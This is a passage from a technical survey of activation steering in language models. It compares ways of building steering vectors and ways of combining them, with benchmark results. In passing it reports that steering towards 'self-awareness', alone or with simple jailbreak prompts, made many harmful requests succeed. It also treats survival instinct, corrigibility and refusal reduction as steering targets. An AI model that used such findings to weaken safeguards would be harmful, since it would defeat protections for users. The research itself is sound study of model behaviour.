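| Survival instinct | 61.7 / 54.5 / 43.1 | 0.89 / 0.14 / 1.46 | −53.3 / +6.3 / +7.4 |
| Wealth-seeking | 63.8 / 53.7 / 55.8 | 0.44 / 0.12 / 2.52 | −24.0 / −5.2 / +9.8 |

The difference of means had the highest multiple-choice score for all seven behaviours, and was also the most effective when Im and Li subtracted the vectors. But in open-ended answers, the classifier did better for three of the seven, and by a wide margin for corrigibility. Their conclusion that the difference of means is best is therefore much better supported for multiple choice than for open-ended answers.

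On questions where the model already preferred the intended answer, adding the difference of means made that answer less likely for every behaviour, by as much as 53 points (last column). This drop is not visible in the average score. The classifier's vector had a small positive effect on the same questions. Im and Li explain that the difference of means is meant to move states without the attribute to where states with it lie. A state that already has the attribute moves just as far and may end up well beyond the normal range.

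However, this comparison reflects the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. Im and Li kept the difference of means at its natural length, rescaled the principal component to length one, and gave the classifier's vector a length equal to the states' standard deviation along it. In the Gaussian example, these lengths would be 2.24, 1 and 0.55. Multiplying the shortest vector by 3, the maximum they allowed, would give a shift of only 1.7. For corrigibility, Im and Li found that the classifier's direction was similar to the difference of means but its vector was much shorter, which may explain both its lower multiple-choice scores and its milder effect on questions the model already answered as intended.

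The PCA vector had almost no effect on refusal, with a score of 64.5 when it was added and 63.0 when it was subtracted. The direction may have been poor, perhaps because it was computed without RepE's alternating signs, or the shift may have been too small.

### AxBench and its prompting baseline

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the methods on far more targets, 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it. The negative examples were 72 ordinary responses to other instructions. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested how well a direction detects the concept in text and how well it steers.

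The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, another model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low whenever any rating is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

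| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| PCA of random differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference of means were equally good at detecting concepts, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high on steering. The probe steered slightly worse than the two PCA methods, although they were much worse at detection. These results, across hundreds of concepts, support Zou and colleagues' finding. However, Wu and colleagues scaled each vector by the largest value that the states reach along it, which gives a shorter shift in directions where the states vary little. They also tried 14 strengths, which probably made up for some of this.

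AxBench tests PCA under unfavorable conditions. Its version of RepE's method pairs examples at random, and its positive and negative examples answer different instructions, so subtracting one from the other removes little of the variation unrelated to the concept. PCA might have done better with closely matched pairs like RepE's.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single direction for both detection and steering, partly by maximizing the probability of responses that contain the concept. Like the other vector methods in the table, it steers by adding a fixed vector, yet it scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. Using a fixed vector therefore does not fully explain the low score of the difference of means. Choosing the direction by its effect on the output seems to help a great deal.

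*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives another reason to treat the ranking with caution. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states down into a large set of directions of which only a few are active at once, had scored only about 0.16 on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to select and name the directions, and obtained scores close to LoRA's. Part of the gain may come from the new names, since a more accurate description of a direction is also a fairer target to score it against.

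Prompting beat every vector in the table by a wide margin. The task suits prompting because a user can tell the model to mention the concept, even where it is out of place. Prompting works less well for some other attributes. Zou and colleagues found that asking LLaMA-2-Chat to be more truthful did not raise its standard TruthfulQA score, but adding their vectors did.

### A broader comparison in 2026

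*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the AxBench comparison with 23 methods and many more measures of side effects. It used the instruction-tuned versions of the same two Gemma models, and this time the positive and negative responses for each concept answered the same instruction. For a test with English prompts on the smaller model, the published table omits every method that improved the overall score by less than 0.1. It includes the difference of means but not the probe or either PCA method.

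The difference of means was the best of these four methods, but it did worse than prompting. It raised the concept rating by 0.31 points out of 2 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the difference of means still raised the concept rating by 0.31, but relevance and fluency each fell by about 0.6. The main advantage of the difference of means was that it kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples.

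Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The result hardly depends on how they weighted the eleven measures. They tried a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both counts. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, this still held in about 90% of cases.

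Methods that learn from the text the model produces generally had a better balance than those that only use statistics of the hidden states. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because such statistics don't directly constrain how behaviour changes. The probe fits this explanation because, although it is trained, it is trained to classify correctly and not to make the model produce the right output.

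The results of such benchmarks also depend on how researchers implement a method. A vector trained only to make the desired responses more likely came last on AxBench, with an average steering score of 0.026, but in the tests by Yang and colleagues, such a vector raised the concept rating by 0.71, more than twice as much as the difference of means did. Small differences between the probe and PCA therefore mean little, but the difference of means beat both in each of these benchmarks.

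In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer an explanation for the advantage of prompting. They compared the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B for the same response with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction changed the states a lot at some tokens and almost not at all at others, and results were similar for other attributes and models. A vector from any of the three methods, added at a constant strength, cannot reproduce this pattern even if its direction is exactly right.

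### What "first-order" means

Steering with a fixed vector is a first-order method, meaning that it applies the same straight shift whatever the input. The name comes from statistics, where the mean is the first moment of a distribution and the covariance belongs to the second. If every hidden state receives the same shift $\alpha v$, then

$$E[h + \alpha v] = E[h] + \alpha v$$

$$\text{Cov}(h + \alpha v) = \text{Cov}(h)$$

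Adding any vector $v$ to the activations shifts their mean without changing the shape of their distribution. This holds even when $v$ comes from logistic regression or PCA, which use the covariance to choose a direction. In later layers, non-linear operations can turn the change in the mean into a change in the covariance.

If the states with and without the attribute are Gaussian and have the same covariance, adding $\delta$ turns one distribution exactly into the other. Suppose instead that the states without the attribute have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis, as before, while those with it have a standard deviation of 1. Adding $\delta$ still aligns the means, but the shifted states are twice as spread out along that axis as the states with the attribute. A state that started 4 above its old mean, or two standard deviations, ends up 4 above the new mean, which is four standard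 deviations for the states with the attribute.

An affine map can correct the covariance as well as the mean. Im and Li cite *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) as an analysis of affine steering. Let $\Sigma_-$ and $\Sigma_+$ be the two covariances. The map has the form

$$h' = \mu_+ + A(h - \mu_-), \qquad A\,\Sigma_-A^\top = \Sigma_+$$

Many matrices $A$ satisfy this condition. The one that moves the states least on average is

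$$A = \Sigma_-^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_-^{1/2}\,\Sigma_+\,\Sigma_-^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_-^{-1/2}$$

In the example, $A$ halves distances from the mean along the first axis and leaves the second axis alone. The shift that a state receives is

$$h' - h = \delta + (A - I)(h - \mu_-)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, so it depends on where the state started. A state 4 above the mean along the first axis moves by $(0, 1)$, one at the mean moves by $(2, 1)$, and one 4 below it moves by $(4, 1)$. If the two covariances are equal, $A$ is the identity and every state again moves by $\delta$.

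Marshall and colleagues' affine correction to CAA removes all variation along the steering vector instead of matching the variation among states with the attribute. Neither kind of affine map corrects differences that don't appear in the mean or covariance, such as a split into two clusters. This is one reason later methods learn a shift that matches whole distributions.

Matching the covariance requires much more data than matching the mean. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, as in the 7B Llama 2 model, the mean has 4,096 entries and the covariance has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With the few hundred contrast pairs typical of CAA, the estimated covariance has no inverse, so the formula for $A$ does not work without further assumptions, such as that the two distributions differ in only a few directions.

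## What happens when steering vectors are added together

The simplest way to steer a model for several attributes is to build a vector for each one separately and add them all:

$$h' = h + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k v_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of attributes, and each vector $v_k$ has its own strength $\alpha_k$. Steering an assistant to be truthful, concise and cautious would take three vectors and three strengths. The weighted sum of the vectors is still one fixed shift, so this is a first-order method.

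An alternative is to pool the contrast pairs for all the attributes and build one vector from them. With the difference of means, this changes very little. If attribute $k$ supplies $n_k$ of the $N$ pairs, the pooled vector is

$$v_{\text{pool}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, v_k$$

which is the same sum, with strengths that depend on the sizes of the datasets. PCA can be worse. Suppose two attributes supply equally many pairs, and their shifts are at right angles with lengths 10 and 4. If the pairs vary little in other ways, the first principal component follows the longer shift and ignores the shorter one.

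A vector built by contrasting texts that show all the attributes with texts that show none differs from a sum of separate vectors because it can capture how the model represents the combination. Zou and colleagues did something similar when they named power-seeking and immorality in a single prompt. But every combination needs its own contrast pairs, and five attributes have 26 combinations of two or more.

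### Overlap and unequal length

Vectors built separately usually overlap and differ in length. Let $\ell_k$ be the length of $\alpha_k v_k$, and $c_{jk}$ the cosine between the vectors for attributes $j$ and $k$. The sum moves the hidden state along the direction of attribute $j$ by

$$s_j = \ell_j + \sum_{k \neq j} c_{jk}\,\ell_k$$

If two vectors with lengths 10 and 4 have a cosine of −0.4, adding them gives a shift of $10 - 0.4 \times 4 = 8.4$ along the first direction and $4 - 0.4 \times 10 = 0$ along the second. The first vector cancels the shift that the second was meant to produce. With a cosine of +0.4, the shifts would be 11.6 and 8, so the second would be twice as strong as intended. Rescaling both vectors to length 10 removes the imbalance but not the overlap, so at a cosine of −0.4 each direction gets a shift of 6 instead of 10.

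Steering vectors for different attributes can differ in length and overlap in direction. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes rotating hidden states instead of adding vectors, measured both for CAA vectors on Llama-3.2-3B. Among the vectors for character traits, the ratio of the longest to the shortest was 2.8 at layer 7, but only 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21. Which trait had the longest vector also depended on the layer. Among vectors for conversational tones at layer 14, "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, while "casual" and "empathetic" had one of 0.46. These similarities also varied between layers, so choosing another layer changes the overlaps but doesn't remove them.

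### Total size

Adding vectors also makes the hidden state longer, which matters because transformers rescale it to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward block reads it. Suppose a hidden state has length 20 and an operator adds five vectors of length 10, all at right angles to it and to each other. The new length is

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 5 \times 10^2} = 30$$

After five vectors are added and the result is rescaled, the original content has two thirds of its former size, compared with 89% after adding a single vector. The vectors also dilute one another, so each is only a third of the total length, compared with 45% for a single vector. Positive overlap between the vectors increases the total length further. If all five pointed the same way, the original content would shrink to 37%.

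When Ghasemi and colleagues added CAA vectors for pairs of traits to Qwen-2.5-7B, they found no strength that worked. On a scale of 0 to 100, coherence was 92.9 without steering, 90.1 at half strength, 45.8 at full strength and 6.0 at double strength. The average score for the two traits, out of 10, was 2.13 without steering and never rose above 2.16. Some of the traits, such as deception and evil, are hard to elicit from chat models. A single vector also damages the text if it is strong enough, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from using two.

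### Interaction

Two vectors can interfere even if they are short and at right angles. Let $f(h)$ be a score for some behaviour, such as the difference between the logits of two answers. For moderate shifts, a second-order expansion gives

$$f(h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2) \approx f(h) + \alpha_1\, g \cdot v_1 + \alpha_2\, g \cdot v_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_1^2\, v_1^\top H v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_2^2\, v_2^\top H v_2 + \alpha_1\alpha_2\, v_1^\top H v_2$$

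where $g$ is the gradient of $f$ at $h$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The last term is the interaction. It disappears whenever $\alpha_1$ or $\alpha_2$ is zero, so no test of a single vector can measure it.

For example, take $f(h) = h_1 h_2$ with $h = (1, 1)$, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. The score starts at 1, and adding either vector alone raises it to 2. If their effects added, both vectors together would raise it to 3, but they raise it to 4. The whole deviation comes from the cross term, so the score would change linearly with strength if each vector were tested alone. In a real model this term could just as well be negative.

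Measuring the interaction takes four runs: one with both vectors, one with each alone and one with neither.

$$f_{12} - f_1 - f_2 + f_0 \approx \alpha_1\alpha_2\, v_1^\top H v_2$$

Five attributes form ten pairs, and each pair can interact in its effect on any of the five scores. Researchers often don't test these combinations. *Where to Steer* (2026), which studies choosing a layer for each input, tests one attribute at a time to avoid interactions. The steering benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also tests only single concepts, although the paper describes combining several as common in real use.

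The cosine between two vectors does not reveal how much they interact. If $e_i$ are the eigenvectors of $H$ and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues, then

$$v_1 \cdot v_2 = \sum_i (v_1 \cdot e_i)(v_2 \cdot e_i), \qquad v_1^\top H v_2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_1 \cdot e_i)(v_2 \cdot e_i)$$

The dot product weights all directions equally, while the interaction gives more weight to those in which the behaviour is sensitive. The vectors $(1, 2)$ and $(2, -1)$ have a dot product of zero, but if the eigenvalues along the two axes are 100 and 1, their interaction is $200 - 2 = 198$.

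Real models seem much more sensitive in some directions than in others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) estimated these second derivatives for CAA vectors on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The score was the probability of one suitable word at the start of the answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the largest eigenvalue was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest in absolute value.

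The 15 most sensitive directions accounted for only about 1–5% of the CAA vector's squared length. Azizi and colleagues removed that part, and the new vector steered open-ended answers better than the original in all 25 comparisons, even though the typical cosine between the two vectors was above 0.974. Steering with the removed part alone moved between 53% and 100% of inputs the wrong way.

Position along a direction is therefore only a proxy for behaviour. In the example with lengths 10 and 4, a net shift of zero suggests that the second attribute will not appear, but confirming this requires checking the generated text. Azizi and colleagues were testing their own correction and estimated the derivatives from 12 prompts per task. They studied one attribute at a time, so their results make large interactions between vectors plausible but do not measure them.

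### Tokens where an attribute is irrelevant

A fixed sum applies every vector at every steered token, although many attributes matter only at some tokens. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, and caution matters more in a recommendation than in a greeting. If only one of the five vectors in the earlier example is relevant at each token, the other four together add an irrelevant shift of length 20, equal to the length of the hidden state. Some later methods use gates to set the strength of each vector at each token.

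In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) found some support for this when they tested 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Formal tone, informal tone and bullet points were among the ten easiest to steer on both models, while rhyme, conditional expressions and screenplay format were among the ten hardest. They suggest that the hard traits are unconventional and affect some parts of the output more than others. But rhetorical questions and capital letters for emphasis also appear only in parts of the output, and both were among the easiest to steer. How familiar a style is to the model may matter at least as much as where it appears.

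### An early test with five behaviours

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran the first systematic test of combined steering vectors in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They built CAA vectors for five behaviours on the 7B Llama 2 Chat model: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, myopia (a preference for immediate rewards), wealth-seeking and political sycophancy. For each behaviour they used 500 two-option questions to build the vector, 200 to tune it and about 300 to test it. The score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour.

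They first tuned each vector alone, trying eight layers and fourteen strengths. They rejected any setting that made more than 5% of answers invalid or made the model give the same answer more than 95% of the time. At layer 15, four of the vectors worked in both directions, with effects of different sizes, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

They then merged the five vectors into one in eight ways. They either took the sum or the mean, either multiplied each vector by its tuned strength or left it as it was, and either added or subtracted the result. Merging mostly failed:

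- Only myopia still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. Even there, subtracting the weighted sum raised the score above its unsteered level instead of lowering it.
- Wealth-seeking lost almost all of its effect under every version.
- For opposition to immigration, adding the merged vector generally lowered the score and subtracting it raised it.
- Some versions made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

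The design explains part of this failure. Taking the mean of five vectors divides each one's strength by five, so the four of the eight versions that did this would steer weakly unless the vectors reinforced one another. In the weighted versions, the strengths for subtraction were 5 for sycophancy and between 0.5 and 2 for the others. Unless the sycophancy vector was unusually short, it contributed the most to the merged vector, even though it was the only one that had no effect by itself. Van der Weij and colleagues note that other ways of combining the vectors might work better.

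Injecting each vector at a different layer looked more promising. They added the myopia vector at layer 11, wealth-seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and opposition to immigration at 15, and varied one shared strength from −2 to 2. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as when each was steered alone. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable, and small strengths moved agreeableness the wrong way. Sycophancy again did not respond. At strengths of −1 and +1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points.

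Van der Weij and colleagues think that injecting the vectors at separate layers disturbs each vector's pattern less than merging them does. But the vectors still overlap, because the residual stream carries each one forward. After layer 15 it contains all five, plus whatever the layers in between added in response. The comparison was also uneven, because they tried 81 shared strengths for separate injection but only a few fixed ones for the merged vectors. The model only had to choose between two answers, so the test didn't measure whether it would still write good text.

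### Later tests of combined vectors

Tests on newer models and open-ended answers have mostly confirmed that effects weaken when vectors are combined. Ghasemi and colleagues added CAA vectors for one, two or three attributes, using the largest strength that kept the text coherent for each combination. They tested all combinations within a set of five tones and within a set of five traits. The table gives the average increase in the target attributes' scores, out of 10, for one, two and three attributes in that order.

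| Model | Tones | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.95 / 0.66 / 0.27 | 1.26 / 0.74 / 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.78 / 0.93 / 0.41 | 1.60 / 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 / 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.80 / 0.58 / 0.35 |

The increase for two attributes was smaller than for one in all six cases, and for traits on Qwen it almost disappeared. Part of the decline for tones may come from the grading. On Llama-3.2-3B, the unsteered model's average score rose from 3.80 for single tones to 5.22 for sets of three, although the sets used the same five tones equally often. The grader may have given higher scores when it rated several tones at once, which would have left less room for improvement. CAA was also the baseline that Ghasemi and colleagues wanted to beat.

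Subbiah and colleagues, who were not promoting a method of their own, got similar results. They built persona vectors for the writing preferences they studied, tuned each one separately at layer 16 or 20, and then combined them two at a time in several ways. In the table, "orthogonalized" means they removed the second vector's overlap with the first. "Tuned mean" is the average of the two vectors at their tuned strengths, and "equal lengths" is the average after rescaling both to length one, multiplied by a shared strength. The trait column gives the change in average trait score from steering for one trait alone, which scored about 76 out of 100 on Qwen and 72 on Llama.

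| Method | Qwen: trait | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and one trait often came out more strongly than the other. The first three methods also made much of the text incoherent. Subbiah and colleagues had set each vector's strength to maximize its trait while keeping coherence at 75 or more. A vector already close to that limit leaves little room for a second one, which is consistent with total size being part of the problem. The three methods also differ less than they appear to, because the orthogonalized and tuned-mean versions use different layers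 whenever the two vectors were tuned to different layers.

Injecting vectors at different layers therefore worked much less well here than van der Weij and colleagues had hoped, possibly because of the attributes and strengths used. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports success with pairs of vectors at separate layers, using attributes whose vectors were nearly at right angles.

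In summarization and email-writing tasks with up to four traits, trait scores fell further under every method, and with four traits the output of most methods showed no sign of them at all. Text from the equal-length methods became more coherent as traits were added, probably because these methods steered less. They average $n$ vectors of length one and multiply by a constant, so each vector's share of the shift is proportional to $1/n$, and is half as large with four traits as with two. If the vectors are at right angles, the length of the whole shift is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the shared strength as traits are added, which would require retuning it for each number of traits.

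### Side effects on attributes nobody targeted

Steering one attribute often changes others, as ITI did when it made answers more truthful but less informative. When vectors are combined, each can also change the attributes that the others are meant to control. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement of these side effects in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark originally called SteeringControl. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, using five methods that included CAA and two based on PCA. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets, which also covered social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement.

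They call the unintended change entanglement. If $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$ and $y_d'$ the steered one, it is

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} (y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

over the $D$ datasets outside the target area. If one score rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, the average change is only −1, but entanglement is about 7.1. The measure counts improvements as well as losses, so high entanglement does not always mean harm.

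Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, and for moral and political judgement. It was above 10% in these areas on Llama and about 5% on the other two models, but stayed below 2% for reasoning. Scores for social behaviour fell by as much as 76%. Making a model refuse less lowered its score on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 28% to the left on one model and 25% to the right on another.

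Side effects also depended on how the researchers built and applied the vector. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama away from claims with no basis in its training data, a PCA vector also made it contradict the prompt less often, while a CAA vector made it do so more often. An operator therefore cannot assume that two attributes will affect each other the same way under every method. Steering strength also matters. In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target kind reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them.

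The results for refusal are less informative about adding vectors. The two methods that changed refusal most remove a direction from the hidden states instead of adding one, and Siu and colleagues tested only reductions in refusal. They also steered one attribute at a time, so they measured how each vector alone affects other attributes, not the cross term that appears when two vectors act together.

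Steering vectors can weaken a model's safety even when they target something else. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In one case, 42% of harmful requests succeeded when the model was steered towards "self-awareness", and 80% succeeded when simple jailbreak prompts were also used.

Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may cause such side effects, but they stress that their data do not establish this. Associations a model has learned can also contribute. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictitious characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character explained science like a rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. Training alone produced little of either behaviour, but when the researchers prompted or steered a model towards one, the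 other tended to appear as well. With prompts, the second behaviour appeared in 45–56% of responses, compared with none in models that had not seen the documents. The researchers created these links deliberately, so the experiment does not show how common such links are in ordinary models.

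## The view that fixed vectors can serve several attributes if combined with care

Steering vectors have mostly worked poorly in combination, but the cause may be how researchers combined them, since most of the vectors worked when used alone. Problems arose when researchers weakened each vector by averaging several, let the longest one dominate, or ignored the overlap between them. On this view, a better rule for combining the vectors would recover much of the lost effect without further training, because it needs only the vectors.

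Combining ready-made vectors is appealing mainly for practical reasons. An operator needs only one vector for each attribute, can add or drop an attribute at any time, and can measure the vectors' lengths and overlaps before steering.

Combining the vectors carefully can correct their layer, strength, length and overlap, but it cannot remove the interaction term, which depends on how the later layers respond to two shifts at once. The view therefore also depends on this term usually being small.

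### A layer and a strength for each attribute

The simplest fix is to keep plain addition but choose better settings for it. Kang and colleagues tried this with output language, conciseness and a safety-related behaviour on Llama-3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. They used difference-of-means vectors from the last token before the answer and scaled them to unit length. For language, they compared 260 English texts with 260 in each of nine other languages, and for conciseness, 540 prompts with and without an added instruction such as "Be concise".

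They first steered for one attribute at a time, testing four layers and five strengths. Steering for language worked best at the earliest of the four layers, and steering for conciseness generally worked best at the second. They then kept these settings for the combined vectors, so they did not have to search over combinations.

| Model | Language: layer, α | Conciseness: layer, α |
|---|---|---|
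| Llama-3.1-8B | 6, 4 | 14, 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16, 4 | 36, 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10, 40 | 22, 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12, 80 | 28, 80 |

The combined score for language and conciseness is the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of answers in the target language, the reduction in length, and a relevance rating from another language model. If 90% of answers are in the target language, relevance is 0.8 and answers are half as long as before, the score is 0.69.

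When Kang and colleagues combined language with the safety-related behaviour, steering scored higher on average than explicit instructions in the prompt on all four models. Steering for all three attributes together also beat prompting on all four. But for language and conciseness, steering generally scored below prompting, and the results varied more between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst on this pair and Qwen2.5-14B did best.

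The language-and-conciseness result is probably the most informative of the three, because both attributes are easy to request in a prompt. Prompting is a weak competitor wherever the safety-related behaviour is involved, since models often refuse when asked for it. In one published example of successful steering, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about vaccination and herd immunity in two short lines of ungrammatical German that left out herd immunity.

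Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may combine well only if they are nearly at right angles. The language and safety-related vectors had cosines close to zero at every depth, while the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in the late layers. This explanation is tentative, because the overlap appears well after the layers where they added the vectors. The overlap was also larger for languages that need more tokens, so it may partly reflect the length of the text.

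The experiment also can't show that separate layers helped, because it had no comparison in which the same pairs of vectors were added at a single layer. In the three-attribute test, the conciseness and safety-related vectors did share a layer, and steering still beat prompting. Subbiah and colleagues put separately tuned vectors at different layers, but trait scores still fell by 19 to 27 points. Finding good settings for each vector on its own is therefore not enough for every pair of attributes.

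### Correcting the overlap

In the earlier example, the vectors for two attributes have lengths 10 and 4 and a cosine of −0.4. Plain addition shifts the hidden state by 8.4 along the first direction and 0 along the second, instead of the intended 10 and 4.

A common repair is to orthogonalize the vectors by subtracting from the second its part along the first. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two directions, each of length one. The part of $4u_2$ that lies along $u_1$ is $-1.6u_1$, so the corrected second vector is $4u_2 + 1.6u_1$ and the sum is $11.6u_1 + 4u_2$. The net shifts are then

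$$11.6 - 0.4 \times 4 = 10, \qquad 4 - 0.4 \times 11.6 = -0.64$$

Correcting only the second vector protects the first attribute, but the second now moves slightly the wrong way. Correcting the first vector instead gives net shifts of 6.8 and 4. The operator therefore has to decide which attribute takes priority. Subbiah and colleagues tested this one-sided correction.

Solving for both targets at once avoids the choice. If $C$ is the matrix of cosines between the directions and $s$ lists the intended net shifts, the required strengths are

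$$\ell = C^{-1}s$$

In the example these are 13.8 and 9.5, and the net shifts are exactly 10 and 4. But the length of the total shift is now

$$\sqrt{s^\top C^{-1} s} = 13.3$$

compared with 9.2 for the plain sum. A longer shift leaves less room for the state's original content once the model rescales it, so the correction may cost coherence. The cost grows quickly as the directions become more opposed, and at a cosine of −0.9 the total length would be 31.5. Positive overlap has the reverse effect. At +0.4, the strengths are 10 and 0, because the first vector already supplies the whole shift that the second attribute needs.

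### Setting a position instead of a distance

After correcting the directions, one still has to choose how far to move the state. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, start from the problem that the same strength can be too weak for one vector and too strong for another. CAA rescales all the vectors in a group to a common length, but adding an attribute to the group changes the strength of the others.

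Instead, they find a useful range for each vector separately, which they call clipping. They steer at many strengths on training questions and record $f$, the average difference in logits between the answer that shows the attribute and the one that doesn't. They then choose the interval from $A$ to $B$, which must contain zero, that minimizes

$$\frac{|f_{\min} - f(A)| + |f_{\max} - f(B)|}{2} + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{f(B) - f(A)}{B - A}\right)$$

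The first term is small when the end points give nearly the lowest and highest scores, and the second rewards a steep rise between them. They set $\gamma$ to 0.1 and rescale the interval so that $A$ becomes −1 and $B$ becomes +1. For power-seeking on the 7B Llama 2 Chat model, the useful range was about −0.6 to 0.5. Above 0.5, stronger steering weakened the attribute.

Their second change, parameterized steering, is the same operation as Marshall and colleagues' affine correction to CAA, except that the scale runs from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. The strength again sets where the state ends up along the steering direction. The direction is still fixed and nothing needs training, but the method is no longer first-order.

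The order of the steps matters when two directions overlap. Suppose a state starts at zero along both directions in the example and the targets are 10 and 4. Setting the first position to 10 puts the second at −4. Setting the second to 4 then requires a move of 8, which lowers the first to 6.8.

Ogasawara and colleagues remove this dependence by changing the coordinates. They write the part of the state that lies in the plane of the two vectors as $z_1u_1 + z_2u_2$ and set $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately. Changing one coordinate does not affect the other, so the order in which they are set no longer matters. The method extends to any number of vectors, as long as none is a linear combination of the others.

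These coordinates are not the same as positions along the directions. In the example, the position along $u_1$ is $z_1 - 0.4z_2$, so changing $z_2$ still moves the state along the first direction. Nor do the coordinates help with plain addition. Raising them by 10 and 4 adds $10u_1 + 4u_2$, which is the original sum with its net shifts of 8.4 and 0. (An appendix describes orthogonalizing differently, as removing one vector's projection onto the other, which does change the sum.)

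They tested pairs of attributes on Llama 2 7B Chat with multiple-choice questions. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one attribute's score as the strength for the other changes. Range is how far steering can move the first attribute's score while the second stays fixed at −1 or +1. The table shows averages for pairs whose vectors have cosines between 0.62 and 0.87.

| Method | Sensitivity | Range, other at −1 | Range, other at +1 |
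|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Parameterized | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set second | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Orthogonal parameterized | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement over addition comes from setting a position, which roughly doubles the range. Orthogonalizing mainly spreads the interference more evenly. With it, both attributes have a sensitivity of 0.83. Without it, one has 0.98 and the other 0.36, an average of 0.67. These values make sense if the score follows the position along $u_1$ more closely than the coordinate $z_1$. Solving for both positions at once would make the order irrelevant and might reduce the interference further, but they did not test this.

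Another test steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward less bias, less toxicity and more truthfulness, each at a strength of +1. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the intended answer.

| Test | No steering | Addition without clipping | Addition with clipping | Parameterized | Orthogonal parameterized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | 59.5 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 72.0 | 69.5 |
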